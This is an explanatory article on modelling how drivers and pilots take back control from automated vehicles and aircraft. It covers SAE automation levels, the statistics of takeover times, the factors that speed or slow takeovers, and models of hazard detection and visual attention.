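# Modelling how people take over control from safety-critical autonomous systems

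## What a person must do when automation hands back control

Many cars, aircraft and other machines can control themselves for long stretches but still depend on a person when the automation fails or reaches its limits. A takeover is the transfer of control from the automation to that person. It begins with the first cue that something needs attention, which may be an alarm or the sight of stopped traffic, and ends when the person has the machine under stable manual control. Engineers and psychologists model how people take over because they cannot test every combination of driver, road and fault, and because a late or clumsy takeover can end in a crash even when the automation worked as designed.

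### Who has to step in

For road vehicles, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 is ordinary driving. At Level 1 the automation either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while a driver supervises. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task under set conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, but needs a person as its fallback. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback within such conditions, and a Level 5 system would do so everywhere.

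At Level 2, the driver must watch both the road and the system, and correct the system without waiting for an alert. The driver remains responsible throughout under the driver-assistance rules from UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts international vehicle regulation.

The fallback user at Level 3 has a looser duty that is harder to define. This person may read or watch a film while the car drives but must take control when the car issues a transition demand, which SAE International calls a request to intervene. SAE's standard requires receptivity rather than monitoring, in the way that a person can hear a fire alarm without watching it. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adds that the person must be able to take over within a time that suits the activities the system allows. Receptivity also covers obvious faults, so a fallback user should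 feel a tyre burst and act even without an alert, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

Airline pilots have a role similar to that of drivers who supervise an automated car, but with far more training and usually more time. Two pilots watch the instruments while the autopilot flies, and they take the controls when it disconnects or does something they did not intend. They may have minutes to work out what went wrong at cruising altitude, but only seconds close to the ground.

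A "remote operator" can be either a remote driver or a remote assistant. A remote driver brakes and steers over a data link in real time, so taking over is much like taking over inside the car, but with less to see and feel. A remote assistant only advises the automation, which does all the driving, so control never passes to a person. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to drive on.

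SAE International defines a person's role by what the system's design requires of them, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver. People's behaviour can fall far short of what their role requires. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites studies that recorded people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence.

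Level 3 cars are rare. Honda launched the first in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW followed in Germany in 2022 and 2024. Both German makers have since retreated from Level 3, which electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes to high cost and the few situations in which the system works. Volkswagen, however, has obtained permission for Level 3 trials on real roads in Hefei, China (Vimal, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*, 2026). Most drivers who share the driving with a machine still do so at Level 2, where they cannot count on an alert.

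### Ten seconds and 300 metres

For example, a car with a Level 3 system might be travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a broken-down lorry that blocks its lane. The system cannot steer around the lorry, so it issues a transition demand 10 seconds before the car would reach it, which is 300 m at constant speed. Some experiments give drivers less warning. In the simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the demand came 7 seconds before a collision scene at 100 km/h, or about 194 m.

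In this example, the person in the driver's seat is reading on a phone. The timings below are invented, but the 3 seconds to the first input are close to the mean of 2.72 seconds that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites from an analysis of earlier studies.

| Time since the demand | Distance to the lorry | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
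| 0 s | 300 m | A tone sounds; the car holds its lane and speed | |
| 1 s | 270 m | The person hears the tone and looks up | Noticing |
| 2 s | 240 m | Hands reach the wheel; the person sees a stationary lorry but cannot yet tell which lane it is in | Understanding |
| 3 s | 210 m | The person brakes lightly, at 2 m/s² | Acting |
| 3 to 6 s | 210 to 129 m | The car slows to 24 m/s; the mirrors show a gap in the next lane | Understanding, deciding |
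| 6 s | 129 m | The person steers towards the gap | Acting |
| 10 s | 33 m | The car is in the next lane, weaving slightly | Stabilising |
| 13 s | Past the lorry | The steering corrections die away | End of the takeover |

Noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and stabilising can overlap. The driver in the table brakes before deciding how to get past the lorry, and keeps looking around while braking. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, represent the process as parallel strands that all start at the first cue. The driver moves their hands and feet to the controls while looking back at the road and getting ready to choose an action. Any strand can finish last. For example, a driver who is eating may know what to do but still have to put the food down. After the first action, the driver enters a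 loop of acting, judging the effect and correcting.

The takeover time that a model predicts depends on whether it treats the driver's steps as sequential or parallel. Suppose the hands need 1.8 seconds to reach the wheel, the eyes need 1 second to settle on the road, and choosing an action takes 2.6 seconds. The driver's first input would come after 5.4 seconds if these steps ran one after another, and after 2.6 seconds, the time of the slowest step, if they ran fully in parallel. Real takeovers fall somewhere between, since a driver must look at the road before choosing a sensible action.

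Takeover time is the time from the transition demand to the person's first deliberate control input, which is 3 seconds for the person in the table. BSI (2023) defines it in much the same way, but Liang and colleagues found that researchers end the measurement at different points. Some end it when the hands return to the wheel, which would give 2 seconds here. Others wait for a conscious input, typically a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m in the second between these two points.

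Takeover quality is how safely the person controls the car after that first input, judged for example by the braking, the position in the lane or the distance to a collision. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and found no accepted standard among them. Some indicators conflict. A driver who brakes hard to stay well clear of the lorry scores well on time to collision, but the ride is rough. The type of hazard also affects the takeover. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crash scenes did.

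If the person never looks up, the car needs to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, such as stopping in its lane. SAE International requires this ability only from Level 4 upwards. A Level 3 system may have it in some places but not others, such as roads without a hard shoulder.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. Under hard braking, at 6 m/s², the car in the example needs 75 m and must begin braking within 7.5 seconds of the demand. At a gentler 3 m/s², it needs 150 m and must begin within 5 seconds. The car therefore cannot hold its speed for the full 10 seconds while it waits for the driver to respond and still stop short of the lorry. Either it must start slowing down during the wait, or the demand must come earlier.

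The same sum gives the person's time budget, which is the time from the demand to the last moment when harm can still be prevented. The budget is 7.5 seconds if braking is the only way out, and slightly longer if the next lane is free for a swerve. Many researchers measure the time to the obstacle itself and would call this a 10-second budget.

If the sensors never register the lorry, no tone sounds. This is called a silent failure. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a car that loses track of the lane markings because of its sensors' limits, and so issues no takeover demand. Takeover time is then measured from the failure, and the person's only cue is the sight of the lorry getting closer. A supervising driver should be watching for it. A fallback user who is on their phone has no such duty under SAE International's definitions, because they have to be receptive only to takeover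 demands and evident faults, and a lorry the system has missed is neither.

### Time required and time available

A takeover can succeed only if the time the person requires is shorter than the time the situation leaves. Neither is a fixed number. People differ from one another and from one moment to the next, and the distance at which sensors pick up a blocked lane changes with weather and traffic. The condition therefore needs a probability. With *R* for the time required and *A* for the time available:

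*P*(*R* < *A*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *R* is the takeover time, *A* is the time budget, and *ε* is the share of takeovers that the designer accepts will come too late. *R* and *A* must be measured to the same endpoint. If *A* ends when the vehicle would reach the lorry, *R* must include the time spent braking or swerving as well as the time taken to begin. A designer who compares only the time taken to begin with the full 10 seconds overestimates the time available by 2.5 seconds.

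The average takeover time is a poor guide to whether the condition holds because, as Liang and colleagues point out, takeover times are skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed durations, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then about 2.8 seconds, well under half of the 7.5-second budget. Yet about one driver in 12 would begin braking after 5 seconds and have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and about one in 70, or some 14,000 per million such demands, would begin too late to stop even at 6 m/s².

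Earlier demands help up to a point. People with more time tend to use more of it, so *R* is not independent of *A*. Liang and colleagues also found that outcomes stop improving and may get worse when the budget is very long, partly because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early demand for a false alarm. They suggest setting the budget by predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre, so whether the budget is suitable depends on how accurate the prediction is.

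Meeting the condition does not guarantee a safe takeover, because the action must also be effective. McDonald and colleagues list this as a separate constraint. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 2 seconds meets the condition but can still crash.

### Prediction, assumption and benchmark

Any figure for *R* depends on a model of the human, such as "the driver brakes within 3 seconds of the demand", and people build such models for quite different purposes.

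A model of how people take over control can be descriptive, in which case it predicts behaviour and measurements can show it to be wrong. Designers use such models in simulation, combining them with the automation's algorithms and recorded vehicle movements from just before a crash to estimate what share of crashes a design would avoid. McDonald and colleagues cite one such simulation that predicted actual crash occurrence to within 3.5%, but warn that a badly chosen driver model can spoil the result.

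The same statement can be an assumption in an argument that the car is safe, and the argument may depend heavily on it even though no one has measured it. Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"), explains that a Level 3 system's demand to take over rests on the assumption that the driver will perceive it without delay, understand the situation correctly and take control. A system designed on that basis switches itself off a set time after the demand. If the driver missed the alert or is still trying to understand it, neither the driver nor the system is then controlling the car, even if no component has failed.

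The statement can also be a benchmark. A regulator may write a simplified human model, called a reference driver, into a rule and require an automated vehicle to avoid every collision that this driver would have avoided. The model then sets a standard for the machine's own driving, and no person takes over control. An experiment cannot refute this standard, so critics can object only that it is too lax or too strict.

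A takeover time that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. Three seconds may fairly describe the average driver and still be a reckless assumption, since a large share of drivers will be slower than average. It would probably be far too lenient as a benchmark for a machine, which isn't delayed by distractions such as a phone.

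## How long people take to regain control

Takeover times vary too widely to be represented by a single figure. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a time that would suit every situation. The experimenters whose work they tabulate recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. A model of takeovers has to reproduce the variation in people's takeover times and the effects of the factors that influence them.

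The mean of 2.72 seconds mentioned earlier comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019). They pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the tasks differed greatly. In one experiment, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a 60-second countdown announced the end of automated driving, and drivers took nearly 20 seconds.

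Most experiments simulate an emergency, but in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without a hazard, in which drivers could resume control at their own pace. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, their 26 drivers, travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

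Averages across many studies agree more closely. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier survey by Eriksson and Stanton, which covered 25 studies and found a mean of 2.96 seconds. The averages probably agree partly because the experiments were similar. Seven seconds was the most common time budget in the 83 articles on takeovers that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, and the time budget affects how long people take.

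### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so that only one thing changed at a time. The table gives the average effect of each change on the mean takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
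| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| A takeover that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |

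Several of these influences can act on one driver at once. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. The model adds effects on the logarithm of the takeover time, so each effect multiplies the time in seconds. For a fallback user who is watching a mounted screen on an empty road and hears an alert at most 8 seconds before a collision, the model gives a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic by 1.20, so a driver holding the device in traffic would take about 3.3 seconds on average.

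A handheld device delays takeover because the driver must find somewhere to put it down, which takes both eye and arm movements. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which moving the arms took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. They would not allow handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. The evidence is mixed for tasks that leave the hands free. McDonald and colleagues list many experiments in which a task made no difference to takeover time and about as many in which it slowed people down.

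Practice greatly improves takeovers, but the benefit soon levels off. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis in which each further takeover brought a smaller improvement than the last, and drivers who had been through a scenario before also crashed less. The type of alert matters too, because a driver absorbed in a film can easily miss a symbol on the dashboard but can notice a tone or a vibrating seat wherever they are looking. Refining an alert that already includes sound or vibration gains little. In one experiment, combining several kinds of signal saved 0.2 seconds.

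Few researchers have tested takeovers without any alert. McDonald and colleagues describe one experiment that comes close to a silent failure, in which the automation switched off after the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady the car.

Drivers take over more slowly in traffic because they have to look around before choosing what to do. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. But takeover times may not keep rising with traffic density. McDonald and colleagues cite a combined analysis of several experiments in which they peaked at 15.7 vehicles per kilometre. A possible explanation given in that analysis is that drivers at this density cannot quickly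 tell whether they can change lanes. In lighter traffic they can easily see that there is room, and in denser traffic they can easily see that there is none, so they brake.

Measurements do not clearly show the expected effect of fatigue on takeovers. McDonald and colleagues review four experiments that found no significant increase in takeover time among tired drivers, although in one of them drivers became slower to look at the road. Other experiments found that tired drivers tended to brake where they might have steered. These results provide little evidence about drivers who have fallen asleep, and the figure for closed eyes in the table suggests a much larger delay. Forbidding phones and films would also remove tasks that help to keep drivers awake.

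Age has no consistent effect either. Zhang and colleagues found none across six experiments, some of which compared groups with average ages near 20 and 70. In a different experiment, which Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. They recommend studying people over 80, which would be a harder test of that explanation.

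### Takeover time depends on the time budget

Drivers tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. McDonald and colleagues fitted a line through mean takeover times from experiments with time budgets of 3 to 30 seconds, and found that takeover time rose by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. An earlier analysis, limited to budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds, found a rise of 0.33 seconds. Drivers in ordinary cars, without automation, also act about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later for each extra second they have before a rear-end collision.

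Not all individual experiments follow the line. In Liang and colleagues' tables, one group of drivers at 120 km/h took 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. Another experiment gave 2.07, 2.98 and 3.47 seconds for budgets of 3, 7 and 11 seconds, but 3.08 seconds for a budget of 15. In a third, drivers were slightly faster with the longer budget.

Zhang and colleagues explain the general pattern with a distinction from braking research between how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they are motivated to act. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors or adjusts the seat before taking over. A measured takeover time therefore reflects the driver's choices as well as how fast the driver can act, and it is hard to tell from the time alone which of the two determined it.

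A designer therefore cannot apply a takeover time measured under one time budget to another. Suppose drivers with a 7-second budget take 3 seconds on average, and a manufacturer wants to use that figure for planned motorway exits announced 30 seconds ahead. On McDonald and colleagues' line, the extra 23 seconds would raise the average by 0.27 × 23, or 6.2 seconds, to about 9.2 seconds. If the car handed over after 3 seconds, most drivers would still be getting ready. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that Eriksson and Stanton warned against setting the lead time for routine takeovers from data on critical ones. Conversely, a 9-second average under a generous budget does not prove that drivers need 9 seconds in an emergency.

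Drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so, which reduces the benefit of an earlier demand. If the average driver uses 0.27 seconds of each extra second to take over, that second adds only 0.73 seconds to the time left for braking or steering. The gain is still worthwhile, but a model that treats takeover time as fixed would overstate it by more than a third.

### Why the mean is the wrong number for a requirement

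The lognormal distribution in the lorry example had a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. These are its main landmarks:

| Point in the distribution | Takeover time | Share of drivers who are slower |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 50% |
| Mean | 2.8 s | 40% |
| 85th percentile | 4.2 s | 15% |
| 95th percentile | 5.7 s | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 8.0 s | 1% |
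| 99.7th percentile | 10 s | 0.3% |

If a system allowed drivers only the mean time to respond, two in five would respond too late. The example is invented, but its skew is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. A lognormal distribution with that ratio has a standard deviation of 0.48 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.5 used in the example.

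A designer who knows both the mean and the standard deviation will still underestimate the number of slow responses if they assume a symmetrical bell curve. In this example, the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about one response in a million beyond 10 seconds, while the lognormal puts about 2,800 in a million there.

Two groups with the same mean can also have very different tails. If the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale were 0.7 and the mean stayed at 2.8 seconds, the median driver would be a little faster, at 2.2 seconds. But the 99th percentile would rise from 8.0 to 11.3 seconds, and more than five times as many drivers would take longer than 10 seconds.

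*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin, gives an example of how relying on the mean takeover time could mislead a designer. Drivers have 5 seconds to respond, and a new interface cuts their mean takeover time from 6 seconds to 4. If the interface speeds everyone up equally, nearly all drivers respond in time. If it mainly helps those who were already quick, about a quarter still crash, even though the mean falls by the same 2 seconds.

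Dinparastdjadid looked for such differences in real data using quantile regression, which estimates how a factor shifts a chosen percentile rather than the mean. The data came from 76 drivers who answered trivia questions on a tablet in a moving-base simulator and had 3, 6 or 9 seconds to take over. Across conditions, the 85th percentile was 0.14 to 1.76 seconds above the mean. For a stopped car that came into view late, the mean was 2.34 seconds and the 85th percentile was 3.72. The time budget, the type of event and the visual complexity of the scene generally affected the 85th percentile more than the median, so a study of averages would have understated their effect on slow drivers.

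Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow the average driver usually widen the spread too. A designer can reasonably use means to compare two alerts, but a high percentile is the better starting point for timing the takeover demand. Eriksson and Stanton make a similar argument, and the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) says they want designers to consider the whole range of times.

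### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Drivers can trade speed for accuracy. Those who grab the wheel at once may not know what is in the next lane, and waiting a second may give them time to find out. McDonald and colleagues report that shorter time budgets make drivers respond faster, but also make them brake and swerve harder, come closer to a collision and crash more often. In Dinparastdjadid's experiment, drivers took an average of 1.52 seconds to respond in visually complex scenes and 1.88 seconds in simple ones. Dinparastdjadid suggests that the complex scenes felt more urgent, and it seems unlikely that drivers understood them sooner.

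Drivers who take over very quickly may have noticed the hazard and begun to act before the takeover demand. The quickest response that Dinparastdjadid kept in the analysis came 0.17 seconds after the demand. The fast end of a distribution can therefore include both people who understood the situation early and people who acted before they understood it.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examines what predicts how quickly and how well drivers take over. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove at motorway speed, then had 7 seconds to take over and change lanes around a collision. For each of the 466 takeovers they analysed, the researchers measured situation awareness (how well the driver perceived and understood the scene and could anticipate what came next) and spare capacity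 (the driver's ability to handle the task minus the task's demands). Both measures combined the drivers' own ratings with eye tracking.

Situation awareness mainly helped to predict quick, reflexive responses. Adding it to a model based only on the driver's age, experience and driving style reduced the error by about 10% when predicting how soon drivers would look back at the road. Spare capacity did not significantly improve that prediction, but it reduced the errors in predicting the hardest steering, acceleration and braking during the takeover by 10 to 14%. Situation awareness did not significantly improve those predictions, so a driver who looks up quickly will not necessarily steer smoothly. Neither measure helped to predict how close the driver came to a collision.

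These are correlations, and the drivers rated their own spare capacity after each takeover. A driver who had just swerved violently might well have given a lower rating because of it, which would make spare capacity look like a better predictor than it is.

In the same experiment, with a fixed time budget of 7 seconds, drivers with less spare capacity took longer to act and then steered and braked more sharply, so a slower takeover is not necessarily a more careful one. When experimenters shorten the budget, drivers act sooner and also handle the car more roughly. A model fitted only to takeover times could reproduce the times in both cases and still get the driving wrong, so it needs to match measures of driving quality as well. Drivers' opinions of their own performance are a poor substitute for these measures, because those who glanced only briefly at their mirrors and felt confident tended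 to be more satisfied.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers on the road, reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean in the meta-analysis. But manufacturers usually use trained test drivers and have them watch the road, so these times are probably a better guide to how quickly an attentive supervisor would take over than to how quickly a fallback user who has been reading would.

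Some features of simulators slow people down. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. For this reason, Dinparastdjadid expects the distributions of takeover times to be less skewed on real roads.

Other features of these experiments make people fast. Volunteers know the experiment is about takeovers and that another demand will come soon. Liang, Kästle and colleagues issued each demand 30 to 60 seconds into a drive, repeated this nine times and told drivers to respond immediately. The Engineer reports that the demands in Eriksson and Stanton's study came every 30 to 45 seconds. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for weeks without a demand, and would then lack the recent practice that saves about 1 second and the anticipation that saves about half a second.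 First responses from unprepared drivers match that situation most closely, and averaging them with later responses gives too short a takeover time.

Experimenters also lose some of the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who does not react before the collision has no takeover time to include in the mean. In the lognormal example, an experiment with a 5-second budget would lose the 8% of drivers who need longer than that, and its mean would fall from 2.8 to 2.5 seconds. Dinparastdjadid removed responses slower than 12 seconds, along with those that came before the demand or implausibly soon after it. These methods are sensible for studying typical behaviour, but the late responses they leave out matter most for safety.

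Even with a perfect simulator, the share of very slow drivers would remain uncertain because the samples are too small. If 650 independent drivers all responded within 10 seconds, the true share of slower drivers could still be as high as 1 in 220, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 300,000 independent drivers, all responding within 10 seconds.

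Zhang and colleagues accept that simulators can show the direction of an effect even when the times in seconds are wrong. Using a handheld phone very likely delays takeovers on real roads too, and a designer can use simulator data to choose between a tone and a flashing symbol. But Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule for a safe time budget. Accidents may come from extreme cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who is asleep.

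## Noticing the alert or the hazard

Models of noticing, the first stage of a takeover, take as input the alert, the visual scene and where the person is looking. Some produce a detection time, and others produce a noisy estimate of what the person perceives. *A statistical model of looming detection* (Boer) treats the perceived size of the vehicle ahead as an uncertain estimate that becomes more precise as the driver keeps looking. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver whose errors in judging distance grow with the distance.

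### How an approaching object grows on the eye

Without an alert, a driver's main cue to a hazard straight ahead is looming, the growth of an object's image on the eye as the distance closes. Suppose a driver approaches an object of width *W*, at distance *d*, with closing speed *v*. The object fills an angle of 2 arctan(*W*/2*d*), which for small angles is very nearly

angle ≈ *W*/*d*

The distance shrinks by *v* metres each second, and differentiating gives the rate at which the image expands:

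expansion rate ≈ *Wv*/*d*²

Dividing the expansion rate by the angle cancels the width and leaves *v*/*d*, the inverse of the time to contact. The driver can therefore estimate the time left from the image alone, without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. This estimate is accurate only while the closing speed stays constant. If the vehicle ahead is braking, contact will come sooner than estimated.

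A car 1.8 m wide, 60 m away and closing at 20 m/s spans a visual angle of 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. Its image expands at 0.01 radians per second, and dividing the angle by this rate gives 3 seconds to contact.

Researchers have usually assumed that people detect an approaching object once its expansion rate passes a fixed threshold. The usual published figure is about 0.003 radians per second, according to *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021). The image of the car in the example is expanding at about three times that rate, and would have crossed the threshold at 110 m, 5.5 seconds before contact. Wann (2011) explains that an approaching object does not seem to move when its expansion rate is below the threshold.

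Narrow objects cross the threshold later. The table applies the threshold to a driver travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary object who needs 75 m to stop under hard braking, as in the lorry example.

| Object | Width | Distance at which looming reaches the threshold | Time left to begin hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 2.5 m | 158 m | 2.8 s |
| Car | 1.8 m | 134 m | 2.0 s |
| Motorcycle | 0.8 m | 89 m | 0.5 s |

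A driver who received the transition demand had 7.5 seconds to begin braking for the same lorry. Hazard lights might reveal the lorry sooner than looming would, but a driver who relied on looming alone would lose more than half of the time budget.

These figures are rough because the threshold is not really fixed. Markkula and colleagues showed 22 people an image of the back of a car, which began to grow as if the car were 20 or 40 m ahead and braking gently. The participants pressed a key when they saw the car getting closer, on average 1.1 to 2.4 seconds after the image began to grow, depending on the condition. They responded at lower expansion rates when the image grew more slowly. A model with a fixed threshold predicted responses too early when the image grew quickly and too late when it grew slowly, sometimes by seconds.

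An evidence accumulation model fitted better for all but one participant. This model adds up the looming signal and some random noise over time until the total triggers a response, so a weak signal lasting two seconds can count as much as one twice as strong lasting one second. The noise also allows for false alarms, and participants did press the key in 6% of the trials in which the car never approached. Markkula and colleagues warn against the fixed threshold partly because courts use it to judge whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash. However, their participants only had to watch for looming, and real drivers would probably detect it later.

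### Where people look and why they miss rare events

Whether someone notices a hazard or a warning light also depends on where they look. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value) model to predict this, mainly for aircraft cockpits. People look more at areas that stand out from the background (salience), change often (expectancy) and serve important tasks (value). They look less at areas far from where they are looking, because moving the eyes and head takes effort. The model adds up these four influences, with adjustable weights, to determine how often a simulated eye looks at each area.

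Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used N-SEEV, an extended version of the SEEV model, to predict whether pilots notice a sudden event. The simulated eye scans the cockpit at two fixations per second. When an event appears, the model records how long the eye takes to land on it. If that takes more than 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gives a miss rate.

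In this model, people often miss rare events because they seldom look where they expect nothing to happen. A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. In 7.5 seconds the eye makes 15 fixations. If each has an independent 10% chance of landing on the event, the person misses it about 21% of the time. If low expectancy halves that chance to 5%, the miss rate rises to 46%.

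Real pilots miss surprising events at similar rates. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in realistic flight simulators and found that pilots missed about a third of surprising events, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already had one. The displays may explain part of that gap. Many of the first-surprise studies included a "highway in the sky", a compelling picture of the flight path on the instrument panel. Pilots with that display missed 55% of first surprises outside, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit whether or not they had already had a surprise, a result the researchers could not fully explain.

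N-SEEV predicted the miss rates in six conditions to within 14 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.73. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since six pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. Wickens and colleagues admit that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second cut-off beyond its fit to the data, including the data they were trying to predict. The model also predicted too small a difference between a first surprise and later ones. It is therefore better suited to comparing display layouts than to estimating how many people will miss a particular failure.

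In SEEV terms, reliable automation lowers expectancy. If a car has handled every slow vehicle for a month, the driver supervising it has little reason to expect that they will have to take over for the next one.

### Looking away from the road

Most models of braking assume that drivers gather no evidence about the road while looking elsewhere. In *Detection and response to critical lead vehicle deceleration events with peripheral vision*, Svärd, Bärgman and Victor (2021) tested this assumption with 83 drivers in a simulator. The drivers played a touch-screen game placed 12, 40 or 60 degrees to the side of the road ahead. During a three-second round of the game, the car in front braked at 10 m/s² without brake lights.

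When the screen was further to the side, drivers took no longer to look back, but they took longer to brake after looking back. Those with the screen at 60 degrees were also less likely to look back before the round ended. The researchers conclude that drivers collect evidence through peripheral vision, because otherwise the position of the screen should have made little difference to their braking after they looked back.

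The finding about when drivers looked back is less secure. Svärd and colleagues counted only glances that began in the roughly one-second window between 1.9 seconds after the braking started and the end of the round. They counted anyone slower as not having looked back in time, so a real delay at 60 degrees could have shown up as fewer detections instead. They also left out drivers who checked the road during the round, who made up about a third of the 40- and 60-degree groups and none of the 12-degree group. This difference suggests that people partly compensate when a task takes their eyes far from the road.

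The angle of the last glance also seems to matter in real emergencies. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US transport research centre Safe-D, analysed 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, which recorded ordinary people's everyday driving. The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each driver would only brake or also steer. Removing the time to contact at the driver's first physical reaction reduced the model's accuracy by 19%. Removing the angle of the last glance reduced it by 8%, and removing the duration of that glance reduced it by about the same amount.

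In one of the decision trees, some drivers whose last glance was at a large angle from the road ahead then steered into a free lane. The researchers suggest that these drivers had been checking their blind spot rather than being distracted. A model that treats every sideways glance as lost time would misrepresent them.

The reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high. Only 37 of the 286 drivers steered, so the researchers duplicated those cases to balance the data. Judging by the published scores, the two responses were about equally common in the test set, so copies of the same event probably appeared in both training and testing. All the drivers were also driving manually. The earlier review by McDonald and colleagues found that people respond similarly in manual emergencies and in takeovers from automation, but more slowly in takeovers, so the same factors may influence takeovers even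 if the timings differ.

### When the automation fails silently

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) measured the delay directly in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* In a simulator, 49 drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, and then with adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a set gap. The van braked six times in each drive. The third and sixth times it braked in the second drive, the adaptive system did nothing and gave no warning.

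Drivers braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they had ordinary cruise control and knew they had to brake themselves. They responded faster to the second failure than to the first. When asked afterwards what had alerted them, 27 drivers said the car had not behaved as they expected, 12 said the van had come too close, and nine had not noticed any failure.

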